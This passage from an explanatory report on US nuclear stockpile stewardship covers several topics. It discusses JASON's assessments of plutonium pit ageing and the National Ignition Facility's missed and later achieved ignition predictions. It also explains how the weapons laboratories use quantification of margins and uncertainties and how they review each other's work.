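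The evidence was weakest on the strength of aged plutonium. Slow laboratory tests found that plutonium becomes stronger with age, but an implosion deforms the metal far faster, and JASON said it was unclear how relevant the measurements were. JASON also said the laboratories had not yet accounted for potentially larger effects that might act in the opposite direction. Nearly ten years later, Reis and colleagues still named the lack of complete data on aged plutonium under explosive drive as the key caveat. The hundred-year figure was a reasonable estimate from the evidence available in 2006, but that evidence did not include the most relevant experiment.

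### A warning in 2019

JASON returned to the subject in 2019 at a Senate committee's request. A full study would have taken more than one summer, so the group wrote a short letter, which the NNSA (2020) sent to Congress the following April. Experiments over the previous decade had found changes due to age in both naturally and artificially aged plutonium. The assessments showed no impending problem, but JASON warned that the codes might be "out of their domain of validity" when applied to aged pits. A pit made in 1985 was seven years old when testing stopped and is now 41. The concern resembles the one about new warhead designs, because an aged pit also differs from what was tested.

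JASON also wrote that the laboratories had given too little priority to research on plutonium ageing. It asked for measurements at the pressures and densities of a real implosion, and suggested exploring subcritical experiments on both new and aged pits. Meanwhile, changes to the boost gas could restore margin, and the laboratories had already made or begun such changes. Altering the high explosive could also restore margin, but might take the weapons further from the designs the old tests covered.

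Finally, JASON urged the government to re-establish pit manufacturing "as expeditiously as possible" while the research continued. It argued that rebuilding the factories and expertise would take so long that, even in the best case, some pits would be eighty years old before the country could replace them. It did not claim that existing pits were failing. The NNSA agreed with the findings and pointed to its plan to make at least 80 pits a year, at two sites, during 2030.

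### The 2026 summary and the late machine

The NNSA began a ten-year research plan in 2021, at an estimated cost of about $1 billion, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons*. Congress asked JASON to review it. JASON completed its study in March 2026 and wrote a two-page unclassified summary. When the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, requested the summary, the NNSA released it in July with both pages of text blanked out, citing an exemption for internal government deliberations. The agency published the summary's text in August but has withheld the full report, according to *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang, 2026).

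The published text of JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) reports that tests before 2010 found no degradation in the properties that matter to a weapon, but that some ageing effects began to appear after that date. The changes are gradual and "do not call into question present weapons performance". JASON gives no new lifetime in years, and expects the laboratories to update their assessment of each weapon by fiscal year 2030.

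Scorpius will not be ready in time for that assessment. According to GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise*, the accelerator is expected to be finished in January 2033 instead of May 2030 and to cost about $2.2 billion instead of $1.8 billion. The cost of its tunnels and utilities has also risen, from $560 million to $830 million. The accelerator's original budget left out some of the testing and integration work, and equipment prices rose. The NNSA also asked for $125 million less for the project in fiscal year 2025 to pay for higher priorities. JASON wants subcritical experiments at ECSE before fiscal year 2030 if possible, and no later than 2035. On the current schedule, Scorpius will miss the first date, and another three-year delay would make it miss the second.

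Without the new data, the laboratories may be tempted to get more out of old data. JASON warns that some statistical analyses are "multivariate, difficult, and risky", especially when they use historical data collected for other purposes. It does not say which data it means, but the old nuclear tests are the obvious example, since the 2006 study searched them for signs of ageing. Tests of older and younger pits might also have differed in design, boost gas or instruments, and any of these differences could hide or mimic an effect of age. JASON asks for thorough documentation and rigorous external review before anyone bases major decisions on such analyses. In 2007 it had judged that the laboratories had already learned all they could about ageing from the tests, given the uncertainties.

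### Two readings of the same evidence

Critics of new pit production think the summary confirms their case. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026), the physicist Dylan Spaulding argues that ageing poses no risk to the existing stockpile and that the new pits are meant for new warheads. The summary of a later article, *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026), describes ageing as a problem that "elite scientists say doesn't exist". That is an overstatement, because JASON found effects of ageing, limited its reassurance to present performance, and recommended establishing production capabilities that "may be needed" if problems develop.

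Supporters of production can cite that recommendation, but their best argument is the time it takes to build a factory. The planned plant at Savannah River may not be complete until 2035. Replacing a thousand pits at 80 a year would then take more than twelve years. A government that waited for proof of serious degradation might not have replacements ready.

This argument supports building the capacity to make pits, but it gives little reason for haste. The NNSA is aiming for at least 100 pits from Los Alamos by the end of 2028, and its administrator, Brandon Williams, justified faster production to Congress mainly by military requirements. Williams (2026), in *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*, requested $4.9 billion for pit production in fiscal year 2027 and $1.5 billion for the whole programme of assessment experiments, which includes the new Nevada machines. The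 critics therefore have the stronger case about the motive for the present pace. Measurements of plutonium cannot settle whether the country needs the warheads, which is a question of military policy.

New pits would also raise the same question that the W87-1 raises about newly made metal. Russ Olson, who directs Los Alamos's weapons experiments in Nevada, told Gibson that the laboratory will need subcritical experiments to check new manufacturing processes as well as ageing plutonium. The laboratory has already scheduled experiments into 2032.

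## The ignition campaign that missed its predictions

Shots at the National Ignition Facility (NIF), Livermore's giant laser, produce fusion, unlike the subcritical experiments in Nevada. Between 2009 and 2012, NIF scientists tried to make a fuel capsule about two millimetres wide release more energy than the laser put in. Their simulations indicated that the design would work, but it fell far short. Although the public can rarely compare such simulations with a full experiment, it could follow both this failure and the ten years of work to correct it.

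### How laser fusion works

NIF's 192 laser beams enter a metal cylinder about a centimetre long, called a hohlraum, through a hole at each end and heat its inside wall until it gives off x-rays. A thin plastic membrane holds a round capsule in the middle of the cylinder. The capsule has an outer shell, a layer of frozen deuterium and tritium inside that, and a little of the same fuel as gas at the centre. The x-rays blast away the outside of the shell, and the recoil drives the rest inward, much as exhaust drives a rocket. The laser pulse lasts about ten billionths of a second.

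The shell squeezes the gas into a hot spot, where nuclei begin to fuse. Each fusion releases a neutron, which usually escapes, and a helium nucleus, which heats the fuel around it. If this heating outpaces the energy losses, fusion spreads into the colder, denser fuel before the capsule flies apart. Physicists call this ignition. The National Academies use a definition that is easier to check, a "target gain" above one, which means the capsule releases more fusion energy than the laser delivers.

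The shell has to reach the centre from all sides at once. If it shrinks to a thirtieth of its starting radius, it travels 29 times its final radius, so a side that moves 1 per cent more slowly lags by 29 per cent of the final radius. If the shell shrinks only to a tenth, the same error leaves a lag of 9 per cent.

A warhead's secondary also uses trapped x-rays to start fusion, and Reis and colleagues describe the physics problems as closely related. HYDRA, the code Livermore's fusion designers use, models the flow of matter and radiation together, as weapon codes do. But fusion scientists publish most of their designs and results, and anyone can check a yield against a threshold the National Academies used in 1997. Some material is still classified, though. A National Academies panel that studied fusion targets published all its conclusions but put some of the supporting material in three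 classified appendices.

### The plan and the doubts about it

When the government was planning NIF, the best codes suggested that a laser could ignite a capsule. The National Academies wrote in 1997 that ignition "appears likely". Miller, who once headed the programme that built NIF, says John Lindl, NIF's chief scientist, told him that the reviewers privately put the chance at 50/50. If that is right, the published report overstated the reviewers' confidence.

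The National Ignition Campaign began in 2005, four years before the laser was complete. *Review of the National Ignition Campaign 2009-2012* (Lindl et al., 2014) describes its goal as building everything that precise ignition experiments would need and, "if possible", achieving ignition by the end of September 2012. The planners knew they did not fully understand the physics or the materials, and they designed experiments to reduce those uncertainties step by step. In 2009 NIF still lacked almost all the necessary instruments. Installing and checking the equipment took about half the three years that remained.

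*The National Ignition Campaign* (Lindl, 2009) presented designs with plastic or beryllium capsules inside a uranium hohlraum filled with helium. Plastic was attractive partly because there was a large body of data on it from two earlier lasers, Nova and Omega, but those experiments were much smaller. Nova was a 120-kilojoule laser, according to a timeline in a talk by Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023), *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion*. NIF reached 1.85 megajoules in 2012, about fifteen times as much.

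Livermore, which needed continued funding for NIF, expected to succeed. In November 2010 its staff presented a plan for a demonstration fusion power plant in the 2020s and a commercial one in the 2030s, according to Nuclear News (2013).

The government did ask outsiders to review the ignition effort. In 2005 the NNSA asked JASON to assess the prospects of ignition by 2010, the year NIF's fusion experiments actually began. *Initial Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Koonin 2010) describes a technical review that Steven Koonin, then the Energy Department's under secretary for science, held at Livermore in October 2010 with a group of independent experts. His visit started a series of quarterly reviews. By mid-2012 the experiments were clearly not progressing as expected. For the Department of Energy's *Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (2012), ten outside reviewers each wrote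 a report and estimated the probability of ignition by the end of that year.

### How far the campaign fell short

The campaign ended on 30 September 2012 without ignition. The NNSA reported that it had met five of its seven main milestones, and that it had tested the chosen design with a laser pulse and target quality "predicted to be sufficient for ignition". The two missed milestones were ignition and significant heating of the fuel by its own helium nuclei. Livermore slowed the pace of its experiments to find out what had gone wrong, according to Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition* (2012).

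A panel of 13 experts from universities, the weapons laboratories and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment reviewed the campaign that autumn, and its report went online the following February. Nuclear News summarised the report as finding that NIF had reached about a tenth of the conditions for ignition. Ignition requires the fuel to stay cool enough to compress well, keep its shape, move fast enough and mix little with the shell, all in the same shot. The capsules had met, or nearly met, each of these four requirements in various shots.

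The panel found that fewer x-rays than expected drove the capsule, for reasons nobody yet knew, and that the compressed fuel was far from round. It also found that the hot spot gained at most a third of the heat it should have from the moving shell. Much more shell material mixed into the fuel than the simulations had indicated, and this cooled the hot spot. The panel's main concern about the simulations was that some models of the key phenomena were "incomplete relative to the physical regimes encountered in a NIF shot".

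Livermore physicists later worked out how much some of these flaws had mattered. In 2016, Clark and colleagues published an analysis of a March 2012 shot, and Kustowski and colleagues reproduce that analysis. Clark's team first simulated a perfectly round implosion and then added the known flaws. The table gives the number of neutrons, which is proportional to the fusion energy. The measured number corresponds to only about one kilojoule.

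| Result for the March 2012 shot | Neutrons | Multiple of the measured yield |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, perfectly round | 3.3 × 10¹⁶ | 79 |
| Simulation, uneven x-rays only (2D) | 3.9 × 10¹⁵ | 9.3 |
| Simulation, support membrane only (2D) | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ | 5.2 |
| Simulation, all the flaws (2D) | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 2.6 |
| Simulation, all the flaws (3D) | 6.0 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 |
| Measurement | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | 1 |

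The most damaging flaw was the membrane that held the capsule in place. Reis and colleagues give the thickness of one such membrane as 110 nanometres, roughly a thousandth of the thickness of a sheet of paper. The designers had put it there but thought it hardly mattered, so having the right equations for the shell and the fuel did not help them predict how badly it would distort the implosion.

The last simulation came within about 40 per cent of the measured yield, which is good evidence that the physicists had found the main causes. But as with the old nuclear tests, matching a known result is weaker evidence than predicting one, and by then the team had the computing power for a detailed three-dimensional simulation.

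### Ten years of changed designs

Livermore recovered by changing the capsule and the laser pulse until the implosion was less sensitive to flaws. The first major change was to raise the power of the opening part of the pulse, called the foot, which makes the shell more stable but the fuel harder to compress. In simulations of a September 2013 shot, the membrane alone cut the yield by a factor of five, compared with fifteen in the March 2012 shot. Uneven x-rays became the main limit, cutting the yield by a factor of twenty instead of eight.

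They then replaced the plastic shell with diamond, put less gas in the hohlraum and shortened the pulse, which made the implosion easier to keep round. Larger capsules absorbed more of the x-ray energy. In late 2020 the fuel began to heat itself more than the implosion heated it, a state called a burning plasma. On 8 August 2021 a shot released 1.35 megajoules from about 1.9 megajoules of laser energy, a gain of 0.7. The shot met one criterion that physicists use for ignition, but not the National Academies' criterion. Livermore then tried to repeat it and got lower yields, because small differences in the capsules and the laser had a large effect.

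In September 2022 the laboratory raised the laser energy to 2.05 megajoules. Annie Kritcher, who led the design work, used HYDRA to show that a thicker shell would make good use of the extra energy and keep more contamination out of the hot spot. On 5 December 2022, a capsule released 3.15 megajoules, equivalent to about three-quarters of a kilogram of TNT. This was a gain of about 1.5 times the laser energy.

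Yields kept rising. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports 5.2 megajoules in February 2024 and a record 8.6 megajoules on 7 April 2025. The record shot used 2.08 megajoules of laser energy, for a gain of 4.13. It was a second attempt at a design that had released 5.0 megajoules a few weeks earlier, so even in 2025 two attempts at one design differed in yield by more than 70 per cent. Livermore attributes the difference to a better target and better laser delivery.

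NIF is now part of the work on new warheads. On 1 October 2025 Livermore exposed gram-sized samples from an old W87-0 pit and a newly made W87-1 pit to neutrons from a 3.6-megajoule shot. The experiment helps show whether the new warhead would survive a nearby nuclear explosion on its way to a target, but it does not test how the warhead itself would explode.

### A forecast made before the shot

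A few days before the December 2022 shot, a Livermore team gave the laboratory's leaders a probability that it would succeed. The team had combined simulations, past measurements and machine learning because HYDRA alone could not predict how often a good design would fail in practice.

The team first worked out what had probably gone wrong in the August 2021 shot and in each attempt to repeat it. Its model described the faults with eight numbers, for things like the timing of the shocks, the unevenness of the x-rays and the amount of mixing. For each shot, the team searched for combinations of faults that would reproduce the measurements. Each search takes about a million evaluations, far too many for a physics code, so the team ran about 30,000 simulations and trained a neural network to imitate the results.

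From the shots together, the team estimated how large each fault tended to be and how much it varied. It assumed the new design would have similar faults. It ran a few dozen simulations of that design, adjusted the neural network to fit them, and calculated the range of yields the faults would produce. This is also calibration, but the team fitted a range of likely faults instead of adjusting one number until the output matched.

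Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* puts the chance of ignition at 50.2 per cent, compared with 17.3 per cent for the 2021 design. The team expected a yield two to three times the 2021 record. The actual yield was 2.3 times that record and fell within the middle half of the predicted range, near the upper end.

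The published probabilities have changed since then. In November 2023, Kustowski and colleagues gave 48 per cent for the new design and 7 per cent for the old one. When the team published its method in *Science* in 2025, it gave 74 per cent for the December 2022 shot. Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* reports that later changes to the model's physics raised the figure, and describes the rise as a gain in accuracy. The changes may well have improved the model, but the higher figure is not evidence that they did, because the team already knew that the shot had succeeded, whereas it had made its prediction of about 50 per cent beforehand.

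That prediction was honest and useful, but one shot could hardly test it, because a 50 per cent forecast is compatible with both success and failure. Kelli Humbird, a member of the team, said at the time that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model". The predicted range of yields is easier to test over several shots. If the model is sound, about half of later shots should fall in the middle half of its range. There would be only about a 1 per cent chance of one or none of ten shots doing so, so that result would be strong evidence against the model. If all ten did, the range would probably be too wide.

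Livermore applied the method to later shots. In their slides, Kustowski and colleagues wrote that those shots "validated the predictions". The abstract of their talk (IAEA, 2023) describes the later predictions only as the beginning of a validation set.

### What the miss implies for warheads

Critics of stewardship can treat the campaign as a test of its methods. The designers had fast computers, long experience and regular outside review, yet they expected ignition from a design that fell far short of it. They learned of the mistake only because they could fire the laser. The laboratories cannot explode a warhead to find out whether it contains something like the membrane, a part that everyone knows about and nobody considers important.

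Miller is more favourable, arguing that ignition shows stewardship can solve hard problems that span many fields of science, and that the facility trains people to question their assumptions. Warhead designers can also draw on the archive of nuclear tests, while the fusion designers had no such record of full-scale successes to start from. The fusion designers were also working at the edge of ignition, where a small flaw could ruin a shot, whereas warhead designers try to stay well away from the point of failure.

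The laboratories had, however, tested some fusion capsules in a classified programme called Halite/Centurion, which used underground nuclear explosions to implode them. Lindl's *The Development of Indirect Drive ICF* quotes a 1990 review that credited the work with "putting to rest fundamental questions about the basic feasibility" of high gain. The designers knew that a capsule could burn in principle, but not whether a laser with far less energy could ignite one.

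The codes predicted better in 2022 than in 2012 largely because the designers were extrapolating less far from their data. The first NIF designs relied on experience with lasers about a fifteenth as powerful. The 2022 forecast was for an 8 per cent increase in laser energy and a slightly thicker shell, and the designers based it on several recent shots of nearly the same design. This fits the National Academies' condition that a new warhead must be close to tested ones. The 2012 miss is therefore a strong warning against certifying an unfamiliar design by simulation, but a weaker one against vouching for a warhead that has changed little since its tests. It is harder to judge how far the warning applies to old plutonium, because nobody can express the difference between an aged pit and a tested one as simply as a ratio of laser energies.

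The recovery is less reassuring about warheads than Miller suggests. It took ten years, and Livermore fired about ten full-scale fusion shots a year, so its scientists had roughly a hundred chances to be wrong and learn from it. Warhead designers get no new tests of the complete device. The fusion programme shows that Livermore's scientists can correct a serious error when experimental results repeatedly contradict their predictions, but not how quickly they would notice one without those results.

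Outsiders will soon have another NIF prediction to check. In April, the NNSA (2026) approved an upgrade that will raise the laser's maximum energy from 2.2 to 2.6 megajoules. Brunton (2026), in *National Ignition Facility Update*, expects the upgraded laser to operate from 2032, if it is funded, and to produce yields above 30 megajoules, more than three times the record. Damage to the optics has forced the facility to limit its shots to 1.9 megajoules. The upgrade would raise the laser energy by about a quarter over the record shot, a larger increase than the one in 2022 but far smaller than the one from Nova to NIF.

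## Margins and uncertainties as a language for confidence

The first ignition capsules had little margin for error. Weapon assessors want to know the margin for each stage of a warhead, meaning how far it is from failing, and how uncertain that margin is. The laboratories compare the two using quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU), and the estimates of how long pits last used a simple form of it. JASON's *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (2005), which the NNSA requested, explains the method using a gasoline engine as an example.

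### Gates and cliffs

Engineers usually work out the error in a result from the errors in its inputs. If the result changes smoothly with each input, they multiply each input's error by the result's sensitivity to that input and combine the products. This method fails when a small change in one input makes the result collapse.

In a cylinder of the engine, the input is the energy of the spark and the result is the energy the burning fuel releases. A weak spark doesn't light the fuel. A strong enough spark does, and the fuel then releases about the same energy however strong the spark was. The threshold is the smallest spark that gives an acceptable result. Near the threshold, the energy released rises so steeply that JASON calls the region a cliff. An engine working there may also be very sensitive to temperature or fuel mixture, and may fire on one stroke and misfire on the next for no visible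 reason.

Ignition as a whole is a gate, because almost all that matters is whether the spark passes the threshold. A warhead's gates include the minimum voltage its detonators need and the minimum yield its secondary needs from the primary. Assessors look for cliffs by changing a simulation's inputs until its results start to jump unpredictably, which JASON's briefers described as a good sign that a cliff is near.

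A weapon has to pass every gate in turn. The simplest form of the method records only whether it passes each one, not by how much. JASON accepted this as a sensible start but warned that a narrow pass at one gate might affect the next, in which case designers would have to simulate the sequence from end to end.

### What a ratio of two means

JASON defines the margin *M* as the nominal value minus the uncertainty *U* minus the threshold. As an invented example, suppose an ignition system normally delivers a spark of 22 units, with an uncertainty of 4, and the threshold is 10. The margin is 22 − 4 − 10 = 8, and the ratio *M*/*U* is 2.

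Whether 2 is good enough depends on what the uncertainty represents. If the spark can never be more than 4 units below its nominal value, the engine always fires, so any positive margin is enough. If 4 is the standard deviation of a normal distribution (a bell curve), the spark misses the threshold only when it falls more than three standard deviations below nominal, which happens about 0.13 per cent of the time. JASON thought this was more reliable than a weapon needs to be, though probably not reliable enough for an engine, which has to fire continually.

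The spark might instead follow a Lorentzian distribution, which also has a central peak but much longer tails, so extreme values are far more common. If 4 is its half-width, the distance from the centre at which the curve drops to half its height, the engine misfires about 10 per cent of the time. The ratio is still 2, but failure is about 75 times as likely. JASON explains a long tail in everyday terms as the chance that something is broken. For the nuclear parts of a weapon there are too few tests to measure the tails, so experts estimate them from simulations and judgement.

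Many people define the margin more simply, as the nominal value minus the threshold. The same engine then has a margin of 12 and a ratio of 3. This definition always gives a ratio exactly one higher than JASON's. The National Research Council, the arm of the National Academies that carried out the 2009 evaluation for Congress, used the simpler definition for a detonator that needs 100 volts, give or take 5, and receives 150, give or take 10. The margin is 50 volts and the total uncertainty is 15, so the ratio is 3.3, compared with 2.3 by JASON's definition.

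The laboratories also disagreed about the size of *U*. In the 2007 annual assessment, Los Alamos set *U* at two standard deviations and Livermore set it at one, according to the National Research Council's *Comparison and Contrast of the Use of QMU*. The table below gives the chance of failing a gate when the reported ratio is 2, under three combinations of these conventions. For the Lorentzian distribution, the half-width replaces the standard deviation.

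| Definition of margin | Size of *U* | Normal distribution | Lorentzian distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal − *U* − threshold | One standard deviation | 0.13% | 10% |
| Nominal − threshold | One standard deviation | 2.3% | 15% |
| Nominal − threshold | Two standard deviations | 0.003% | 8% |

With a normal distribution, a reader who doesn't know the conventions could misjudge the chance of failure by a factor of about 700. The conventions matter much less with a Lorentzian distribution because of its long tails, and even a margin-to-uncertainty ratio of 10 leaves about a 3 per cent chance of failure.

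The laboratories also disagreed about the threshold. Los Alamos set the minimum yield of the primary at the point where the weapon still gives more than 80 per cent of its total yield, and Livermore set it at more than 90 per cent. Livermore's stricter threshold reduced its margins, but its narrower uncertainty raised its ratios of margin to uncertainty, so nobody could tell from the ratios alone which laboratory was more cautious.

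### Where the uncertainty comes from

Assessors estimate much of *U* by running a code many times with different inputs. The National Research Council's *Use of the QMU Methodology* points out how much the estimate depends on who chooses the inputs. In the calculations the committee saw, the analysts treated every value within a chosen range as equally likely, so the spread of the results partly reflected that choice. Varying more inputs would almost certainly have widened the spread. The laboratories regarded *U* as an outer limit on the error but could not prove that it was one, so they wanted margins well above it.

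Designers adjust parameters, known as knobs, to make the codes match the old tests. The committee said that four of these knobs together represented the largest gap in scientific understanding of a nuclear explosion. JASON had reported progress on one of the main knobs in 2005 and wanted its uncertainty below about 5 per cent.

A single ratio also doesn't distinguish faults in individual warheads from mistakes about the whole type. The committee described two imaginary types of weapon. Loose manufacturing makes 10 per cent of the first type fail. Weapons of the second type are nearly identical, but scientists are unsure of some property of their materials, and there is a 10 per cent chance that none of them will work. Firing two weapons of the first type raises the chance of at least one success to 99 per cent. Firing two or even fifty of the second type leaves it at 90 per cent. The committee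 suggested that the laboratories state both the fraction of weapons that should work and their confidence in that fraction.

Some uncertainty may also be impossible to remove through research. Some physical systems, such as the weather, amplify tiny differences until the outcome becomes unpredictable. JASON could not tell how far this applies to nuclear weapons, because the United States never ran a series of identical tests. When a test gave an odd result, it was as plausible that the result had a hidden cause as that it happened by chance.

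### How the laboratories adopted the method

The method arose from a complaint about management. After 1992 the laboratories did a great deal of science, but outsiders could not see how it helped keep particular weapons working, and many saw it as what JASON called "a giant sandbox". In 1997 a committee advising Livermore praised the quality of individual projects and asked for documents measuring how much each project mattered to the stockpile.

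Los Alamos and Livermore began developing a common approach in 2001. Two of their senior managers, Bruce Goodwin of Livermore and Raymond Juzaitis of Los Alamos, set it out in a 2003 paper. *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (Goodwin and Juzaitis, 2006) explains that a group of experts follows a weapon through each stage of its operation and draws up a "watch list" of the things that could make it fail. The laboratories then estimate a margin and an uncertainty for each item and divide the margin by the uncertainty to get a "confidence ratio", which must be above 1 for every item. In one refurbishment, separate teams drew up the list and did the work.

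The two laboratories compiled the list differently. Los Alamos divided the explosion into stages and set a range of acceptable values for each, which it called a performance gate. Livermore started from what might go wrong, such as cracked explosive, corroded metal or a changed manufacturing process. If both lists are complete, they should largely agree, so a difference could reveal an omission.

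JASON found the method useful in practice. The ratio was between 2 and 10 for most of the possible failures the laboratories had studied. Designers changed at least one component because its ratio was unsatisfactory, accepting a small loss of margin elsewhere. Managers could also use the ratios to decide where to spend money. But the assessors who calculated a ratio were also free to decide whether it was high enough, and JASON observed that they seemed satisfied with that arrangement.

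JASON also heard sharply different descriptions of the method. Some scientists saw it as a branch of statistics. JASON thought this was a mistake because there were so few tests of any one function. Some feared it would displace expert judgement. Senior designers worried that their younger colleagues would trust simulations and neglect the old tests, while some younger designers expected an endless search for "impossibly quantitative answers to ill-posed questions". A 2004 review by the Science Council, a group that advises the NNSA, had reported some hostility among designers. Laboratory managers disputed this and said their staff were committed to the method. JASON asked the heads of the two weapons programmes to write a new, authoritative definition of the method.

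In 2006 GAO reported that the laboratories still calculated and combined uncertainties in different ways. Goodwin and Juzaitis had required the margin to exceed the uncertainty "significantly", without defining the word. The NNSA had stated that the method's development was 10 per cent complete at the end of fiscal year 2004, but its officials could not show GAO how they had measured this. The agency replied that the laboratories were already using the method effectively and that GAO had given it too little credit.

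GAO also repeated a more basic objection from the Science Council, which had seen no method, even in principle, for combining the separate margins into an overall probability that a weapon would work. Suppose a weapon has twenty gates and a 0.13 per cent chance of failing each. If the failures are independent, it fails about 2.7 per cent of the time. If the same few faulty weapons fail at every gate, the failure rate is only 0.13 per cent. Analysts cannot tell from the ratios which case applies. JASON answered that the margins-and-uncertainties method need not produce an overall probability. It distinguished reliability, which analysts may be able to calculate, from the confidence the President needs from the laboratories, which no ratio can supply.

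The National Research Council called the method "sound and valuable" in 2009 and urged the laboratories to use it more widely. It also found that their lists of gates were incomplete and that they had not finished applying the method to some of the gates they had listed. The NNSA and each laboratory told the committee they were drafting written guidance, but none had finished it six years after the Goodwin and Juzaitis paper. Without a document defining the method, reviewers could not check whether analysts had followed it.

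### How often the tests surprised the experts

Margins and uncertainties are expert judgements, and JASON thought the public needed some measure of the experts' competence. It imagined a member of Congress asking them, "Why should we believe what you say?" It recalled that NASA had once put the chance of a fatal Space Shuttle crash at one in 100,000. The real rate was between one and two in a hundred.

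JASON proposed counting the nuclear tests that had surprised their planners, either because the yield was not what they expected or because a device gave a nuclear yield when it should have given none. The count measures the experts' judgement because it includes every wrong prediction, whatever the technical cause. JASON estimated about 24 such surprises in nearly 1,200 tests, or 2 per cent. With the usual total of 1,054 tests, the rate would be 2.3 per cent.

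The figure of 24 came from informal conversations with people at the weapons laboratories, and JASON did not check it against the records. JASON suggested that a historian from outside the NNSA, not a weapon designer, make a careful count for publication. The historian would first have to decide how far a yield must differ from the prediction to count as a surprise.

JASON thought 2 per cent probably overstated the risk for today's weapons, because designers had tested and analysed them more carefully than earlier types, and because some tests had deliberately explored things nobody understood well. It made a similar calculation for the Shuttle. The record of earlier space launches would have suggested a failure rate of up to 10 per cent, which is at least five times too high, but NASA's own figure was at least a thousand times too low.

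The estimate is less comforting because it measures experts who were still testing and could correct their ideas after each surprise, whereas their successors have had no such correction since 1992. A mistake in the stockpile would also be more serious than a surprise in a test, because it could affect every warhead of a type, as with the committee's second imaginary weapon, rather than a single device. GAO listed nine weapon types in 2006. If each had an independent 2 per cent chance of containing such a mistake, there would be about a 17 per cent chance that at least one type did. The true chance may well be lower for weapons that designers tested repeatedly.

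### The method in 2026

The method has remained in use despite doubts about its definition. Livermore's *Applying QMU to Nuclear Weapon Stewardship* calls it a principal measure of how well weapons perform, and describes work to extend it from the whole explosion to individual parts. JASON's 2019 letter on plutonium, which the NNSA sent to Congress, describes it as the current approach to assessing the health of the stockpile.

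The language of margins and uncertainties now shapes the decision about new pits. In its March 2026 summary, JASON defines a pit's lifetime as the point at which ageing causes an unacceptable loss of margin in a given weapon. The assessments due by fiscal year 2030 will give margins and uncertainties as a function of pit age. JASON says these figures inform the annual certification, military planning and the schedule for making and reusing pits. It also wants the laboratories to explain the uncertainties to military planners, who might otherwise treat a lifetime as a fixed date.

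The National Research Council judged the ratio of margin to uncertainty most effective for following one weapon over time, for example to decide when to replace the bottle that holds its boost gas. If the same people use the same definitions every year, a falling ratio is informative even when its absolute value is hard to interpret. JASON and the Council both advised caution in comparing ratios between weapons or laboratories.

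Outsiders can see the definitions but hardly any of the numbers. The 2026 summary gives no margin, uncertainty or ratio for any weapon, and it omits how much loss of margin would be unacceptable. GAO recommended that the laboratories document one agreed method and lists the recommendation as implemented, but the entry does not specify which conventions they agreed on. The quality of an analysis is also hard to assess. Schroeder writes in *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3* that Sandia, where engineers can test many of their components directly, still had no formal processes for judging how credible such an analysis is.

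Mathematicians have tried to make the ratio of margin to uncertainty more exact. *Hypothesis Testing for Validation and Certification* (2013) constructs such a ratio from simulation runs and experiments, with a precise rule for combining errors, so that a given value corresponds to a definite statement of confidence. An outsider could then interpret the number without knowing a laboratory's practices, although it would cover only the requirements that somebody had thought to test.

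### Failures missing from the list

A larger margin or a smaller uncertainty doesn't protect against a failure that nobody has listed. The engine's ratio of 2 for its spark doesn't help if the fuel pump is cracked and isn't on the watch list. A weapon is only as reliable as its weakest gate, and adding a gate to the list can lower the smallest ratio but never raise it, so the smallest ratio on an incomplete list is a best case.

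A partial list can also lead to the wrong repair. The National Research Council warned that "blind application" of the method could hide a failure or even cause one. If the list included yield but not safety, adding plutonium to a primary would look like a clear improvement, even though it would make an accident more dangerous.

JASON acknowledged that the laboratories might have missed a failure mode entirely, but argued that this possibility should not hold up the work. It reasoned that anyone can raise an unknown danger against any method short of renewed testing, and that designers by then understood nearly everything about weapon design at least qualitatively. This is a fair reply to the demand for certainty but a weaker description of how experts go wrong, since NIF's designers would probably have left the membrane that spoiled their capsules off any watch list.

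JASON's argument also depended on designers who had seen tests fail, and JASON expected trouble when they retired without passing on all they knew. Many of them were still available to help with the lists in 2005, but a designer who was 30 at the last test is now 64.

Goodwin and Juzaitis did not claim that their lists were complete. They wrote that history pointed to a major surprise in the stockpile every few years, and they called the problems nobody yet knew about the most daunting. Their remedy was to have people outside the design team search for what it had missed.

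## How Los Alamos and Livermore review each other

Los Alamos and Livermore are the only U.S. laboratories that design nuclear explosive packages, so each is the best place to find experts who can spot what the other has missed. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) defines peer review as review by experts who are independent of the work but could have done it themselves. By that definition, JASON's scientists, who may come from other fields, are expert reviewers but not peers.

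The government founded Livermore in 1952 partly to guard against groupthink at Los Alamos. The two laboratories went on to compete in more than 50 formal design contests, but before 1992 they reviewed each other's work only occasionally, often after a test had failed. In one case, Los Alamos scientists showed that a Livermore concept for an x-ray laser powered by a nuclear bomb was infeasible. The laboratories relied on nuclear tests for most of their checking, so when testing stopped, they had to rely much more on each other's reviews.

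### The W76 and the W80

The first intensive review of the new era covered the W76, a Los Alamos warhead for submarine missiles. In 1996 and 1997, two teams separately examined its design, test history and inspection results, and judged whether it still met the military's requirements. One team came from Los Alamos and Sandia's New Mexico site, the other from Livermore and Sandia's California site. This "dual revalidation" helped identify the parts that needed replacing, although the Navy had considerable influence over the final list. The teams were not wholly independent, because both relied mainly on the same Sandia component specialists in Albuquerque.

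Instead of repeating the exercise, the laboratories turned to smaller, less formal reviews, which seemed less cumbersome. In March 2002 the Panel to Assess the Reliability, Safety, and Security of the United States Nuclear Stockpile (2002), which Congress had set up, asked for stronger and better-documented review between the laboratories. It wanted reviewers to compare possible remedies as well as look for faults.

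In 2001, Livermore took on the refurbishment of the W80, a cruise missile warhead that Los Alamos had designed. Neither laboratory had ever been responsible for the continuing evaluation of a weapon the other had designed. Livermore's scientists had to study the whole design and build their own baseline model before they could plan any changes. Los Alamos then reviewed Livermore's work several times, and responsibility for the nuclear explosive package passed to Livermore.

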